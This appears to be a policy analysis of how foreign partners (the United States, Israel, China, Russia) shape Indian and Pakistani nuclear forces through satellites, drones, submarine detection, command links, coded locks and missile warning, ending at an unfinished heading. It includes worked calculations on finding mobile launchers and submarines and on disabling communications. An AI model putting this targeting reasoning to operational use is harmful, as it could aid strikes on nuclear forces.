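India had few means of finding mobile missile launchers in 2003. Clary and Narang found that its capabilities had improved greatly by 2018, with many of the improvements coming from abroad.

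| Sensor | 2003 | 2018 | Foreign contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Indian optical satellite | 5.8 m | 0.65 m | None listed |
| Best commercial optical satellite | 0.61 m | 0.31 m | American firms |
| Radar satellites | About 8 m, from a Canadian satellite | 1 m on India's own, 0.25 m commercially | India bought one of its two from Israel; Europe's Airbus sells the sharpest images |
| Longest-range drone | Searcher, 300 km | Heron, 1,000 km | Both from Israel |

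Satellite images also became more frequent. By 2018 the American company Planet had about 150 small satellites, which photographed most places every day at a resolution of 3 to 5 metres. India could also expect intelligence from Israel, which had six imaging satellites. The Israeli Heron drones probably made the most difference, because they could reach almost any part of Pakistan and stay there. In 2003 India's drones could not have reached most of Balochistan, Pakistan's large western province.

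A retired Indian military imagery analyst wrote in 2017 that nothing could be hidden from satellites. But Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal, another former commander of India's nuclear forces, wrote in 2019 that a first-use policy would require surveillance able to detect, identify, track and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in real time, by day and night and in all weathers.

Clary and Narang doubted that India was close to meeting that standard. They thought its sensors might locate a large fraction of Pakistan's long-range weapons. But even a strike that destroyed 90 percent would leave perhaps five missiles, and India could not rely on its missile defences to stop them. Pakistan could also build launchers and decoys faster than India could learn to find them.

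Pakistan could also disperse its nuclear-capable fighters. They normally fly from four airfields, but at least 35 runways in the country are long enough for them, and the Mirage 5 might be able to use 43 more. To be confident of destroying the dispersed aircraft, India might need either nearly 100 warheads or precise knowledge of where almost every aircraft was.

India's inventory has improved unevenly since then. Cartosat-3, which had not yet launched when Clary and Narang wrote, has a resolution of up to 0.25 metres, according to CENJOWS's *Seeing the Battlespace*, a July 2026 study by an Indian defence think tank. Fast-turning gyroscopes let it turn between targets during a pass, according to eoPortal's *Cartosat-3*. India also has newer radar satellites and EMISAT, which locates radars by their transmissions and so could help drones avoid air defences.

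India's weak point is its small number of satellites. CENJOWS reports that older ones such as Cartosat-2C could take up to four days to return to the same place, which gave a rival time to move equipment undetected. Two replacements then failed to reach orbit: the radar satellite EOS-09 in May 2025 and EOS-N1, built to detect camouflaged equipment, in January 2026. A planned network of 52 satellites should shorten the gaps between passes. Until it exists, India has very sharp pictures of Pakistani bases but relies on drones, commercial firms and partners for most of its coverage between passes, and the firms may stop selling images during a war.

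### The US-India geospatial agreement

The United States and India signed the Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement (BECA) on 27 October 2020, during a military standoff between India and China in the Himalayas. It provides for the exchange of maps, nautical and aeronautical charts, and satellite data, some of it classified. According to Singh (2020), an analyst at the United States Institute of Peace, American officials had previously gone through a careful process before sharing satellite information about Tibet and western China, and BECA let them share it in real time when they chose to.

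The agreement may also have helped India to obtain drones. CENJOWS calls it a prerequisite for buying the American MQ-9B, which depends on secure geospatial data and communications. Singh, however, said the lease of the armed Predator drones that India was leasing in 2020 was not directly tied to the defence agreements, although they had created the right conditions for it.

Pakistan's foreign ministry objected on the day BECA was signed. In a statement reported in Dawn's *US move to share military data with India alarms FO* (2020), it called the supply of advanced hardware, technology and knowledge to India a threat to strategic stability, but it did not explain how BECA itself would be used against Pakistan. Defence analysts told the newspaper that the data would make Indian missiles more accurate and add American surveillance to India's own.

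Ghaffar, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Pakistan, wrote that neither India nor Pakistan had a reliable submarine force, so both had relied on their warheads and launchers being widely dispersed and hard to find. She argued that real-time American data would remove that protection for Pakistan and might tempt India to strike first, especially if India also trusted its missile defences. Pakistan, in her view, would have to respond with more weapons and a faster space programme. She added that Washington had never promised to limit the exchange to data about China.

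According to Singh's summary, American and Indian officials replied that the agreements deter both China and Pakistan. No public evidence shows that the United States has given India the positions of Pakistani launchers, but Pakistani planners cannot rule out that it has.

Ghaffar's argument is much stronger for fixed targets than for moving ones. Precise coordinates and elevation data help missiles hit a garrison, airfield or tunnel entrance, and help cruise missiles and drones navigate. Good maps also show which roads and bridges can bear a heavy launcher and where it might hide. This kind of preparation was missing in Iraq in 1991. None of this information goes out of date quickly, so India could collect it over years and keep it if relations with Washington worsened.

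A satellite image of a launcher on the road is out of date within minutes. If the United States delivered the image to India 5 minutes after taking it, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of 35 square kilometres. After the further 28 minutes that the cruise missile in the earlier example would take to arrive, that area would be about 1,500 square kilometres. To destroy the launcher, India would need a continuous feed from a sensor overhead, and BECA provides no such sensor. In a crisis, American officials would also have to keep approving the transfer while they were presumably trying to prevent a nuclear war.

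### Pakistan's new satellites

Pakistan has been adding satellites quickly, mostly with Chinese help. ThePrint's *Pakistan's spy satellite network watching India has grown faster than ever* (2026) counted six new Earth-observation satellites between January 2025 and June 2026. An American rocket launched the smallest. In late November, Business Standard's *Why China's space link with Pakistan matters to India* (2026) still put the number launched on Chinese rockets at five.

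| Satellite | Launch | Rocket | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAUSAT-1 | 14 January 2025 | American | Small imaging satellite |
| PRSC-EO1 | 17 January 2025 | Chinese | Optical |
| PRSC-S1 (apparently ThePrint's "PRSS-2") | 31 July 2025 | Chinese | High-resolution imaging |
| HS-1 | 19 October 2025 | Chinese | Hyperspectral |
| PRSC-EO2 | February 2026 | Chinese | Optical |
| PRSC-EO3 | 25 April 2026 | Chinese | Optical |

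The launches are commercial. CGWIC (2026), the state-owned Chinese company that arranged the PRSC-EO3 launch, says it has carried out three launches so far under a 2022 agreement with SUPARCO, Pakistan's space agency. Pakistan describes the satellites as civilian. Its entry for PRSC-EO1 in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025) lists uses such as land mapping, agriculture and disaster management.

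Indian writers do not believe that this is the whole purpose. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power think tank, states that Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, approved the space programme as part of a plan for "strategic objectives". If true, this would suggest military interest at the highest level, but it does not establish what any one satellite does. The same camera can photograph a field or a barracks, and most of India's satellites are ambiguous in the same way.

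HS-1 records hundreds of narrow bands of colour, which can reveal what a surface is made of. The Week's *Built to watch India?* (2026) and ThePrint both stress its military value, since such data can help distinguish camouflage netting from leaves. Such sensors usually record less spatial detail than an ordinary camera, so they are better for flagging a suspicious patch of forest than for identifying what is under it.

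PRSC-EO3 has drawn the most attention because of its orbit. Most imaging satellites fly almost over the poles in a sun-synchronous orbit, which brings them over each place at about the same local time, so shadows match from one picture to the next. PRSC-EO1 is in such an orbit, tilted 97.5 degrees to the equator. COMSPOC, an American satellite-tracking company quoted by ThePrint, found that PRSC-EO3's orbit is tilted only 38 degrees, at a height of about 554 kilometres. This contradicts ThePrint's statement in the same report that all six satellites are sun-synchronous. At that tilt, the satellite never passes beyond 38 degrees north or south. COMSPOC concluded that the orbit allows more frequent passes between 20 and 40 degrees north at the expense of global coverage and steady lighting.

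Geometry gives a rough idea of the gain. Averaged over many days, the time that a satellite with tilt i spends over each square kilometre at latitude φ is proportional to

1 / √(sin² i − sin² φ)

Over Kashmir, at 34 degrees north, PRSC-EO3 gets about three times as much viewing time as a sun-synchronous satellite, and over Delhi it gets a little more than twice as much. If its camera can tilt far enough to cover 500 kilometres to either side, it has three or four chances a day to photograph a site in Kashmir.

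Those chances come on successive orbits about 96 minutes apart, however, followed by a gap of most of a day. Between two passes a launcher can travel more than 60 kilometres. The passes come about 27 minutes earlier each day, so they move through day and night in a cycle of roughly seven and a half weeks. For about two weeks of each cycle, all the passes over Kashmir happen in darkness and the camera records nothing useful.

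Quwa's *How the PRSC-EO3 and S1 Satellites Reveal Pakistan's Future Plan* gives two likely reasons for accepting these drawbacks. First, the fighting of May 2025, in which China allegedly supplied images from its own satellites, showed that Pakistan could not obtain and use fresh images fast enough. Second, PRSC-EO3 may be a rehearsal for a larger network. In September 2025, Pakistan signed an agreement with the Chinese company PIESAT for 20 satellites and a factory in Pakistan, and PIESAT's designs include a low-tilt orbit. Several satellites spaced around similar orbits would largely eliminate the long gaps and dark weeks.

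PRSC-EO3 also carries an experimental processor for analysing images on board, according to a Pakistani foreign ministry statement in *Pakistan successfully launches indigenous satellite from China* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. If the processor works, it could save some of the minutes that strongly affect the result of the search-area formula.

For now the satellites are a modest threat to India's mobile launchers. ThePrint says they can track movements in real time, but also that together they cover Indian territory at least once every two days, and a launcher can cross several states in that time. They are more useful for watching airfields, air-defence sites and troop concentrations. Such monitoring could steady a crisis by showing Pakistani leaders that no invasion is coming.

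Satellite images are now less likely to show whether India is preparing a nuclear strike. Clary and Narang report that India has begun to keep some missiles in sealed canisters, probably with the warheads already attached. Crews once had to attach the warheads before a launch, and a satellite might have seen them doing it. An image of a quiet base is therefore less reassuring to Pakistan than it used to be, however often its satellites pass.

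### How vulnerable launchers have become

Sensors have multiplied since Lieber and Press warned in 2017 that hiding was becoming less effective. Their argument applies most strongly to states like Pakistan, whose rival would have to find dozens of long-range weapons, whereas the superpowers faced thousands. CENJOWS similarly argued in 2026 that constant surveillance from space, much of it commercial, has left far less room for deception.

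Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the main obstacle to a disarming strike is the time between detection and impact, because an attacker must track a launcher or submarine until a weapon arrives. They accept that software could sift more data and find more targets, but doubt that it would easily meet the strike's real-time demands. CENJOWS's own figures on four-day gaps and cloud cover support this doubt, at least for India at present.

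In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled surprise attacks on China's nuclear forces and found that China's ability to retaliate had long been far from assured. He argued that China relied on the attacker being unable to be certain of destroying every weapon. A state can therefore still deter even if new sensors make its forces much easier to find, provided that its rival cannot be sure in advance of destroying them all. This is less reassuring for Pakistan than for China, which has about eleven times as much territory to hide weapons in.

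Both sides of the debate are partly right, because they are largely describing different times, before and after launchers leave their bases. Sensors have made bases very hard to hide but have done much less to help an attacker follow launchers that have already scattered. The most dangerous time is therefore the start of a crisis, when many launchers are still at base and India's images of their garages are most valuable.

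Pakistan's natural response is to send its launchers out early. Dispersal protects them, but it looks like preparation for an attack. Clary and Narang also warn that moving nuclear weapons around a country with many militants increases the risk of theft. A partner's images can damage crisis stability in this way even if India can never use them to track a launcher on the road.

### Finding submarines

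Light and radar waves hardly penetrate seawater, so hunters mostly listen for a submerged boat. The passive sonar equation describes whether they will hear it:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

The signal excess is SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT, with every term in decibels, a logarithmic scale. SL (source level) is the submarine's own noise, TL (transmission loss) is the sound lost on the way to the sensor, and NL (noise level) is the background noise of the sea. AG (array gain) is the advantage of an array of microphones that can favour one direction, and DT (detection threshold) is the margin the operator needs to recognise a submarine. When SE is zero, the operator has an even chance of detecting the submarine.

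If a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, the background noise is 70, and the sensor has an array gain of 20 and a detection threshold of 5, the sound can lose 65 decibels and still be detectable. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions loses that much over about 1.8 kilometres. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter halves the range to 0.9 kilometres, so each sensor covers a quarter of the area. In shallow water, where the surface and seabed trap sound, detection ranges can be longer, but quietening then reduces them by a larger factor.

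The search-area formula also applies to submarines. If a radar operator detects a submarine's mast and a patrol aircraft arrives two hours later, a boat travelling at 10 km/h could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. The crew would need roughly 130 listening buoys to cover that area against the noisier boat and about 500 against the quieter one.

The United States has strengthened India's anti-submarine forces. It has sold India P-8I patrol aircraft, which carry buoys, radar and torpedoes, and India has ordered MQ-9B drones, whose radar can search the surface for long periods. Better buoys and processing raise the array gain (AG) and lower the detection threshold (DT) in the sonar equation. Fast aircraft and long-endurance drones shorten the time since the last sighting, which often matters more. Horowitz and colleagues add that uncrewed vessels might one day follow missile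 submarines continuously, which would keep the search area from growing.

China is helping Pakistan make its submarines harder to find. Under a 2015 agreement, Pakistan is to receive eight Hangor-class submarines, four built in China and four in Karachi with Chinese technology. NDTV reports that the first entered service on 30 April 2026. An ordinary diesel-electric submarine has to raise a mast every few days to run its engines and recharge its batteries, and at those times it is noisy and visible to radar. The Hangor class has air-independent propulsion, which generates power without outside air and typically allows a submarine to stay under for a couple of weeks at low speed. The Indian drones would therefore have far fewer masts to find. Russia has similarly helped India by leasing it nuclear-powered submarines, on which Indian crews gained experience.

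A hard-to-find submarine does most for stability when it carries nuclear missiles that can reach their targets from safe waters. India's Arihant has a confirmed nuclear role. It entered service in 2016, test-fired its K-15 missile in August 2018 and, according to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, had completed its first deterrent patrol by that November. The K-15 has a range of about 750 kilometres, enough to reach Pakistan but not China's large cities. A second submarine of the same type, Arighaat, joined Arihant in 2024.

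No Pakistani submarine has a publicly confirmed nuclear role. In January 2017, Pakistan tested the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile with a stated range of 450 kilometres, and its military said the missile could carry "various types of payloads". Clary and Narang presumed that the Chinese boats, like Pakistan's five older submarines, could carry it. Neither Pakistan nor China has said that the Hangor class will carry the missile with nuclear warheads. The P-8I and MQ-9B aircraft have no nuclear role.

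The Babur-3's short range reduces the benefit of quiet propulsion. The missile cannot reach any major Indian city from Pakistani waters, so a submarine on a nuclear mission would have to approach the Indian coast, where Indian aircraft and ships are most numerous. To threaten a given coastal city, it would have to stay inside a half-circle of about 320,000 square kilometres. That is still a very large area to search with buoys that each cover ten square kilometres or less, so India's best chance of finding the submarines is while they are in port.

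Clary and Narang expect that this would tempt India to attack the harbours at the start of a war. India would have an ordinary military reason to do so, since the same boats can sink its ships. If Pakistan had secretly put nuclear missiles on some of the boats, an Indian commander who believed he was fighting a conventional naval battle could unknowingly destroy part of Pakistan's deterrent.

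## Communications and control of nuclear forces

A submarine that has evaded the rival's patrol aircraft, or a launcher hidden in a forest, is no use for retaliation until its crew learns that the government wants it to fire. Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and links through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons or hold them back. Partners have supplied parts of this system to India and probably to Pakistan, but much less openly than they have supplied drones and satellites.

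### Always and never

Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to go off otherwise, whether by accident, after a theft or because an officer acts alone. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. The "always" requirement depends on communications, because an order has to arrive. To prevent accidental or unauthorised use, some states store warheads apart from missiles or require two people to act together. Weapons may also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming them without authorisation.

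A state needs its crews to be able to retaliate but not to fire without permission, and these demands conflict when war cuts communications. If a crew needs a code from the capital, destroying the capital may leave the weapon useless. If the crew already has the code, it can still retaliate, but it can also fire without permission. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) argues that every nuclear-armed state gives its crews the physical ability to fire at some point, and that states differ mainly in when.

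| When crews gain the ability to fire | Narang's examples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | United States in the Cold War, British submarines | An accident or unauthorised launch at some point over many years |
| Early in a crisis | Pakistan and North Korea, probably | Inexperienced crews holding usable weapons under attack |
| In the middle of a war | South Africa's plans in the 1980s, which used the weapons to summon help | Help arrives too late |
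| Late, perhaps after a nuclear attack | China | The order never gets through |

Governments hide these arrangements, so Narang infers most of them from each state's strategy. He also distinguishes the ability to fire a weapon from the authority to fire it. Pakistan's leaders could forbid a battery commander to fire without orders, but if they have given him an assembled, unlocked weapon, he can fire it anyway.

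### An order to a mobile launcher

Khan (2019), a former Pakistani brigadier who teaches at an American naval college, describes Pakistan's chain of command in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, decides on nuclear use. Its secretariat, a military body called the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), controls the weapons from day to day. In peacetime, the SPD stores the warheads apart from the missiles.

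As a crisis grew, SPD would send warheads to the launchers and crews would attach them before any order to fire. If the Authority then decided to use a warhead, SPD would transmit the order and release a code over a network separate from the one for conventional forces. Khan thinks the warheads probably have codes built in at assembly, so the crew would have to enter the right code before the weapon could work. Two or three people would have to act together.

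The last part of the route, to the launcher, is the hardest because the launcher moves. A buried cable is difficult to jam or intercept, but it reaches only prepared sites. Radio can reach a launcher on the road, but an enemy can jam it, and any reply may reveal the launcher's position. A communications satellite can cover the whole country if it keeps working and its signal overcomes jamming.

India's prime minister alone can authorise nuclear use, as Ramana and Borja (2019) note in *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India*. A magazine reported in 1998 that India would send agreed codes over several separate channels so that the forces could check that an order was genuine. India reportedly also used to divide each weapon among three organisations. The atomic energy department held the nuclear core, the defence research organisation held the rest of the warhead, and the armed forces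 held the missile, so none of them could launch alone. Keeping missiles in sealed canisters, probably with warheads attached, removes that barrier, so preventing an unauthorised launch depends more on codes and the two-person rule.

### Reaching a submerged submarine

Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves, and it absorbs high frequencies fastest. For ordinary seawater, the loss in decibels per metre is roughly

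0.0345 × √f

where f is the frequency in hertz. The table assumes that a receiver can still read a signal that has lost 50 decibels in the water, which means that its power has fallen by a factor of 100,000.

| Signal | Frequency | Loss per metre | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-wave radio | 3 megahertz | 60 dB | Under 1 m |
| Very low frequency (VLF) | 20 kilohertz | 5 dB | 10 m |
| Extremely low frequency (ELF) | 76 hertz | 0.3 dB | About 170 m |

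The result for VLF fits the 8–10 metres that Singh and Pal (1993), two Indian defence scientists, gave in *Submarine Communications*. An analyst in Defense News' *Pakistan unveils VLF submarine communications facility* (2016) put the depth at about 20 metres. More power adds little depth, since a station in this example would need nearly 100,000 times as much power to reach 20 metres instead of 10. The retired Indian vice admiral Bangara writes that the submarine Arihant would receive its launch order hundreds of feet down. He must be overstating the reach of the signal or thinking of an antenna that floats near the surface while the submarine stays deeper.

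Low-frequency signals need enormous antennas, because a 20-kilohertz wave is 15 kilometres long, and they carry little information. The American submarine broadcast runs at 50 baud, or 50 signal changes a second, according to *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*, by the Federation of American Scientists. If each change carries one bit, an order of 100 characters takes 16 seconds, while a one-megabyte satellite image would take almost two days. Extremely low frequency (ELF) signals are slower still, but navies that have ELF can use it to call a submarine up to a depth where VLF works.

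A submarine cannot carry a very low frequency (VLF) transmitter of useful size. Pakistan's submarines can send messages from the surface, but while submerged they can only receive them, Dawn reported. Commanders ashore therefore cannot tell whether a submerged submarine has received an order, so they have to repeat it. Pakistani crews bring their submarines closer to the surface at agreed times to listen, which makes the submarines easier to find.

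The masts are also easy targets. *Take Charge and Move Out*, an article in the Indian magazine Vayu Aerospace, describes how the US Navy uses relay aircraft to avoid depending on them. The aircraft flies in a tight circle and trails a wire several kilometres long, most of which hangs almost straight down and acts as a VLF antenna. The article urges India to acquire such aircraft, ideally with American help.

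### Who built the stations

The American company Continental Electronics helped to build India's present VLF station. It states in its *VLF/LF Case Histories* that it was a subcontractor to the Indian firm Larsen & Toubro on a project commissioned in 2014. It supplied the transmitter, the control system and the radio design of an antenna with two 470-metre masts. The system can transmit at up to 400 baud, eight times the American rate. The Indian Navy opened the station at INS Kattabomman, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, in July 2014.

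American help with the earlier station is much less certain. Vayu Aerospace says that the United States reportedly collaborated on the station, which it says was completed in 1986, but names no source. The Indian Navy's *VLF Transmitting Station Commissioned at Tamil Nadu* (2014) says that a similar facility had been operating for 24 years, which would mean it opened in about 1990. India began work on another station in October 2024. Shukla (2024), an Indian defence journalist, put its cost at 32 billion rupees. Russia's known contribution is technical advice on a base for India's nuclear-powered submarines, according to Force India's *Rain of Deterrence*.

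Pakistan unveiled its first very low frequency (VLF) station in November 2016, at the naval base PNS Hameed near Karachi. Defense News names no foreign builder, so Chinese involvement is only a guess. The head of a Pakistani state engineering commission attended the unveiling, which may suggest that much of the work was domestic.

The head of SPD also attended, which is better evidence of a nuclear purpose than the station itself, since any navy with submarines can use one. The Pakistani nuclear expert Mansoor Ahmed told Defense News that the announcement essentially confirmed a preliminary sea-based nuclear force. The nuclear purpose is clearer in India's case because Arihant has a confirmed nuclear role and Indian writers say it would receive launch orders by VLF. The 2014 transmitter is therefore the best-documented example of partner-supplied equipment in either country's nuclear communications.

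### Encrypted radios and satellites

The Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement (COMCASA), which India and the United States signed in September 2018, allows the United States to transfer encrypted communications equipment to India. India's American-made aircraft, such as the P-8I, can then exchange classified data with American forces. Singh thinks the agreement would help mostly in complex exercises and that its most likely real use would be in disaster relief, though he adds that it would also help if the two countries fought together.

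No public evidence connects COMCASA equipment to Indian launch orders. India would have good reason not to use the equipment for those orders, because the United States designs the encryption. The agreement could still affect nuclear forces by helping India hunt submarines. If an American aircraft detects a Chinese missile submarine and passes the contact to an Indian P-8I in seconds instead of an hour, the Indian crew has a far smaller area to search.

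The United States has made India at least one broader offer. After the two countries signed a cooperation agreement in January 2004, a State Department spokesperson said that Washington was ready to "help India" with command and control. Ramana and Borja found no confirmation that India then received any such technology.

China has helped Pakistan build and launch communications satellites, including PakSat-1R and PakSat-MM1. They carry civilian traffic and could relay orders to launchers anywhere in the country. Khan reports that SPD controls Pakistan's space agency, SUPARCO. This makes it plausible that nuclear forces use the satellites, but the South Asian Voices account of the programme and its military implications documents no such use.

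BeiDou is another possible link because, unlike other navigation systems, it lets users send short messages as well as find their position. Sewall and colleagues give the maximum message length as 78 bytes or 1,200 Chinese characters. These figures are inconsistent, but even 78 bytes would be enough for a short coded order. The launcher could also confirm receipt, which a submerged submarine cannot do.

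To confirm an order through BeiDou's messaging service, a launcher has to transmit, which allows the network to calculate its position. This would reveal the locations of Pakistan's nuclear forces to China, and a rival that intercepted the transmission might also find the launcher. Messages also require special receivers and access to suitable ground stations. Pakistan reportedly has access to BeiDou's restricted service, so its forces may be able to use encrypted signals, but this does not show that they use them for nuclear orders. A cautious planner would probably keep messaging as a backup for launchers that have lost all other communications.

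### Redundancy and the single supplier

Nuclear forces use several links because any one of them may fail. Suppose that three links each have a 30 percent chance of failing in a war. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose that all three depend on one foreign supplier and that there is a 10 percent chance of a cut-off, which would disable them together. In the other 90 percent of cases, they fail independently as before:

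0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027 = 0.124, or 12.4%

The shared supplier makes a complete loss of contact more than four times as likely. The ten percent figure is an assumption, but suppliers have cut off recipients before.

| Links | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent links | 2.7% |
| Three links, one of them from the supplier | 3.3% |
| Three links from the supplier | 12.4% |
| Four links from the supplier | 10.7% |
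| Three from the supplier and a poor home-made one that fails 70% of the time | 8.7% |

The risk never falls below 10 percent, however many links the recipient buys from this supplier. Adding a poor home-made link reduces the risk more than adding a fourth link from the supplier, even though the latter works more than twice as often while the service lasts. For Pakistan, an old-fashioned radio network of its own might be more useful than another Chinese satellite.

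Links can also fail together for reasons unrelated to a supplier. One air raid may destroy both a satellite ground station and the cable junction beside it, and a cyberattack may disable every channel that runs the same software. The 2.7 percent figure is therefore a best case even for a state that builds everything itself.

### Locks as a stabilising transfer

The United States first used permissive action links, which are coded locks, on a large scale to control weapons it had stationed with its allies. By the early 1960s, allied forces in Europe had aircraft and missiles ready to carry American warheads, with few physical barriers to unauthorised use. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 so that an ally, or an enemy who captured a weapon, would need an American code to use it. A modern lock is part of the warhead's design and limits the number of attempts, but Narang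 stresses that it only delays a determined user who has the weapon and enough time.

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that militants might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. Pakistan received helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training. The administration also considered sharing permissive action links, but decided the law did not allow it.

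Two sets of rules made it difficult for the United States to give Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. The American Atomic Energy Act tightly restricts the sharing of information about weapon design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any "non-nuclear-weapon state" make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it puts Pakistan in that category because Pakistan had not tested a weapon before 1967. France had, so the treaty was less of an obstacle when Washington advised the French on nuclear security. The more closely a lock is tied to the parts that fire the warhead, the more its design reveals about them, which weakens the argument that a lock makes a weapon safer without helping anyone to build it. Fitting a lock to a Pakistani warhead would also have required Pakistan to reveal the warhead's design.

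According to Sanger and Broad, Pakistani officials also suspected that American technology might contain a hidden "kill switch" with which Washington could disable the weapons. Pakistan had reason to refuse even without evidence of such a switch, because its engineers would have had to check every chip and might still have missed a master code known only to the manufacturer. If Indian leaders came to believe that the United States could disable Pakistan's weapons, Pakistan's deterrent would be weaker even if no switch existed. A transfer meant to prevent accidental or unauthorized use would thus have raised doubts about whether the weapons would work when ordered.

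Pakistan says it has developed its own coded locks. The Pakistani newspaper Daily Times notes that no authentic information about them is public. Khan thinks codes are likely but doubts that they match the technology of the Cold War superpowers. Guards, training and general advice on procedures were easier for Pakistan to accept because they did not involve the warheads themselves. But these measures are most useful while the weapons are in storage, and locks matter most after the weapons leave it.

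### Delegation or rapid first use

Khan sets out three choices for Pakistan in a crisis. It could leave its weapons in storage, where they are safest from accidents but exposed to attack. It could disperse the warheads and missiles separately and join them when ordered, though the order might come too late. Or it could disperse complete weapons and give field commanders instructions to follow if communications break down. He considers the second option very unlikely and expects the system to lean towards the third, with some authority delegated in advance.

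This choice is especially dangerous with the Nasr missile, which has a range of only 60–70 kilometres. Its crews would have to wait near the front, where an Indian advance could overrun them. In 2002 the head of SPD named four developments that might lead to nuclear use: the loss of territory, the destruction of forces, economic strangulation and internal upheaval. A brigadier who has lost contact with the capital can see only his own part of the battlefield, so he would struggle to judge any of them. Narang warns that Pakistan might then have ten red lines for nuclear use instead of one.

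Better communications would reduce the need for early delegation of the ability to fire nuclear weapons. On Narang's account, Pakistan and North Korea delegate early because they do not trust their communications to survive. China can wait because it appears confident that its orders would still get through, and it reportedly practises assembling and releasing weapons as if a nuclear attack had already taken place. However, states with good communications may still delegate. The United States had the best communications of any nuclear power but still let its submarine crews hold weapons they could fire on their own.

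Better communication links could also help a government coordinate a first strike. The Indian strategist Bharat Karnad, quoted by Ramana and Borja, argues that keeping missiles in canisters allows India to strike pre-emptively if intelligence reveals a coming attack. Fast communications and quicker advice to commanders from AI would make that option more practical.

Whether a partner's communications link helps more with a first strike or with retaliation depends on the type of link. A state that strikes first chooses the moment and still has its ordinary networks, while a state that retaliates has to use whatever survived the attack. Links that are slow but hard to destroy, such as VLF relay aircraft and buried cables, therefore help mainly with retaliation. Fast links that carry images and target positions are much more useful for attacking mobile launchers. COMCASA equipment and communications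 satellites are closer to the fast links, though a satellite that kept working through a war would also help with retaliation.

A durable communications link will not calm a crisis if the recipient's leaders expect the partner to cut it, because they may still delegate control of nuclear weapons early. Indian threats similarly give Pakistan a reason to hand over nuclear codes before fighting starts. Narang cites suggestions by former Indian nuclear commanders, including Nagal, that India would try to block Pakistan's nuclear communications in a war.

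An Indian attack on the VLF station near Karachi could be as ambiguous as one on the harbours, since the station also serves submarines that carry only conventional weapons. If Pakistan had nuclear missiles at sea by then, the submarine crews would hear the broadcast stop and would not know whether the cause was damage to a radio mast or the destruction of their government.

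## Missile warning and missile defence

Even leaders who can communicate with their forces need to know whether an attack is under way. Russia says it is helping China build a missile-warning system, and India has reportedly discussed buying a large Russian warning radar. The United States shares warning data with Israel, Japan and South Korea. Russia has also sold India air defences that can stop some ballistic missiles, and Pakistan says China has offered it a missile-defence system. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are so short that warning is more useful for alerting interceptors and sheltering leaders than for deciding whether to retaliate.

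### From launch to predicted impact

Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile's engine. They record the time and place of the launch and a rough heading. GAO, the American government's audit office, lists launch detection and missile tracking among the uses of such satellites. The engine burns for a few minutes at most, and once it stops, the missile is much cooler and harder to follow from space.

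Ground radars then track the warhead, measuring its distance from the delay of the echo and its speed and direction from repeated measurements. Above the atmosphere only gravity acts on the warhead, so a computer can predict where it will land. The range grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a 1 percent error in speed moves the predicted impact point of a 700-kilometre missile by about 14 kilometres. That is enough to confuse a capital with an air base outside it. Neither kind of sensor can detect whether the warhead is nuclear.

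The curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect a missile. A missile fired over 10,000 kilometres climbs to about 1,300 kilometres, and even at that height it is below the horizon of any radar more than about 4,300 kilometres away. A radar beside the target would detect the missile only in roughly the last third of its flight. States gain warning time by placing radars near their borders, and gain more by using satellites.

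Under a rule called dual phenomenology, the United States wants confirmation from two physically different sensors, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, before it treats a launch as an attack. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 American military instruction on missile warning. The instruction divides the work into detecting an event, judging whether it threatens anyone, and notifying command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

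### The time left to decide

According to the US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. The table covers three distances and assumes that the alert takes four minutes and that sending an order and firing takes another four. The flight times are for the path that needs the least energy, and a flatter path would be quicker.

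| Distance | Example | Flight time | Left after the alert | Left for a decision to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | United States to China | 32 min | 28 min | 24 min |
| 2,500 km | Western China to much of India | 13 min | 9 min | 5 min |
| 700 km | Islamabad to Delhi | 6.5 min | 2.5 min | None |

The commander of Russia's warning forces has spoken of "tens of minutes" of warning, which Felgenhauer (2019), in *Russia Exports Its Missile Early-Warning Knowhow to China*, interpreted as a little over 20. That is very little time to wake a president, brief them and get a decision about nuclear war, but it is enough to make launch on warning possible.

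On these assumptions, a missile fired between Islamabad and Delhi would arrive too soon for the country under attack to decide on nuclear use while it was in flight. Leaders would have to decide before the rival fires or after its warheads land. Two and a half minutes of warning might be enough to get a prime minister into a shelter or launch interceptors. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have infrared warning satellites, but even the best sensors from a partner would not allow a decision in flight, because the two capitals are too close together.

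An accident in March 2022 illustrates the pressure that missile warnings can create. India fired a BrahMos cruise missile, developed with Russia, into Pakistan during what it called routine maintenance. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile, which spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace and crashed without killing anyone. The sensors correctly detected a missile but could not show that India had not ordered an attack.

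### Russia's help to China

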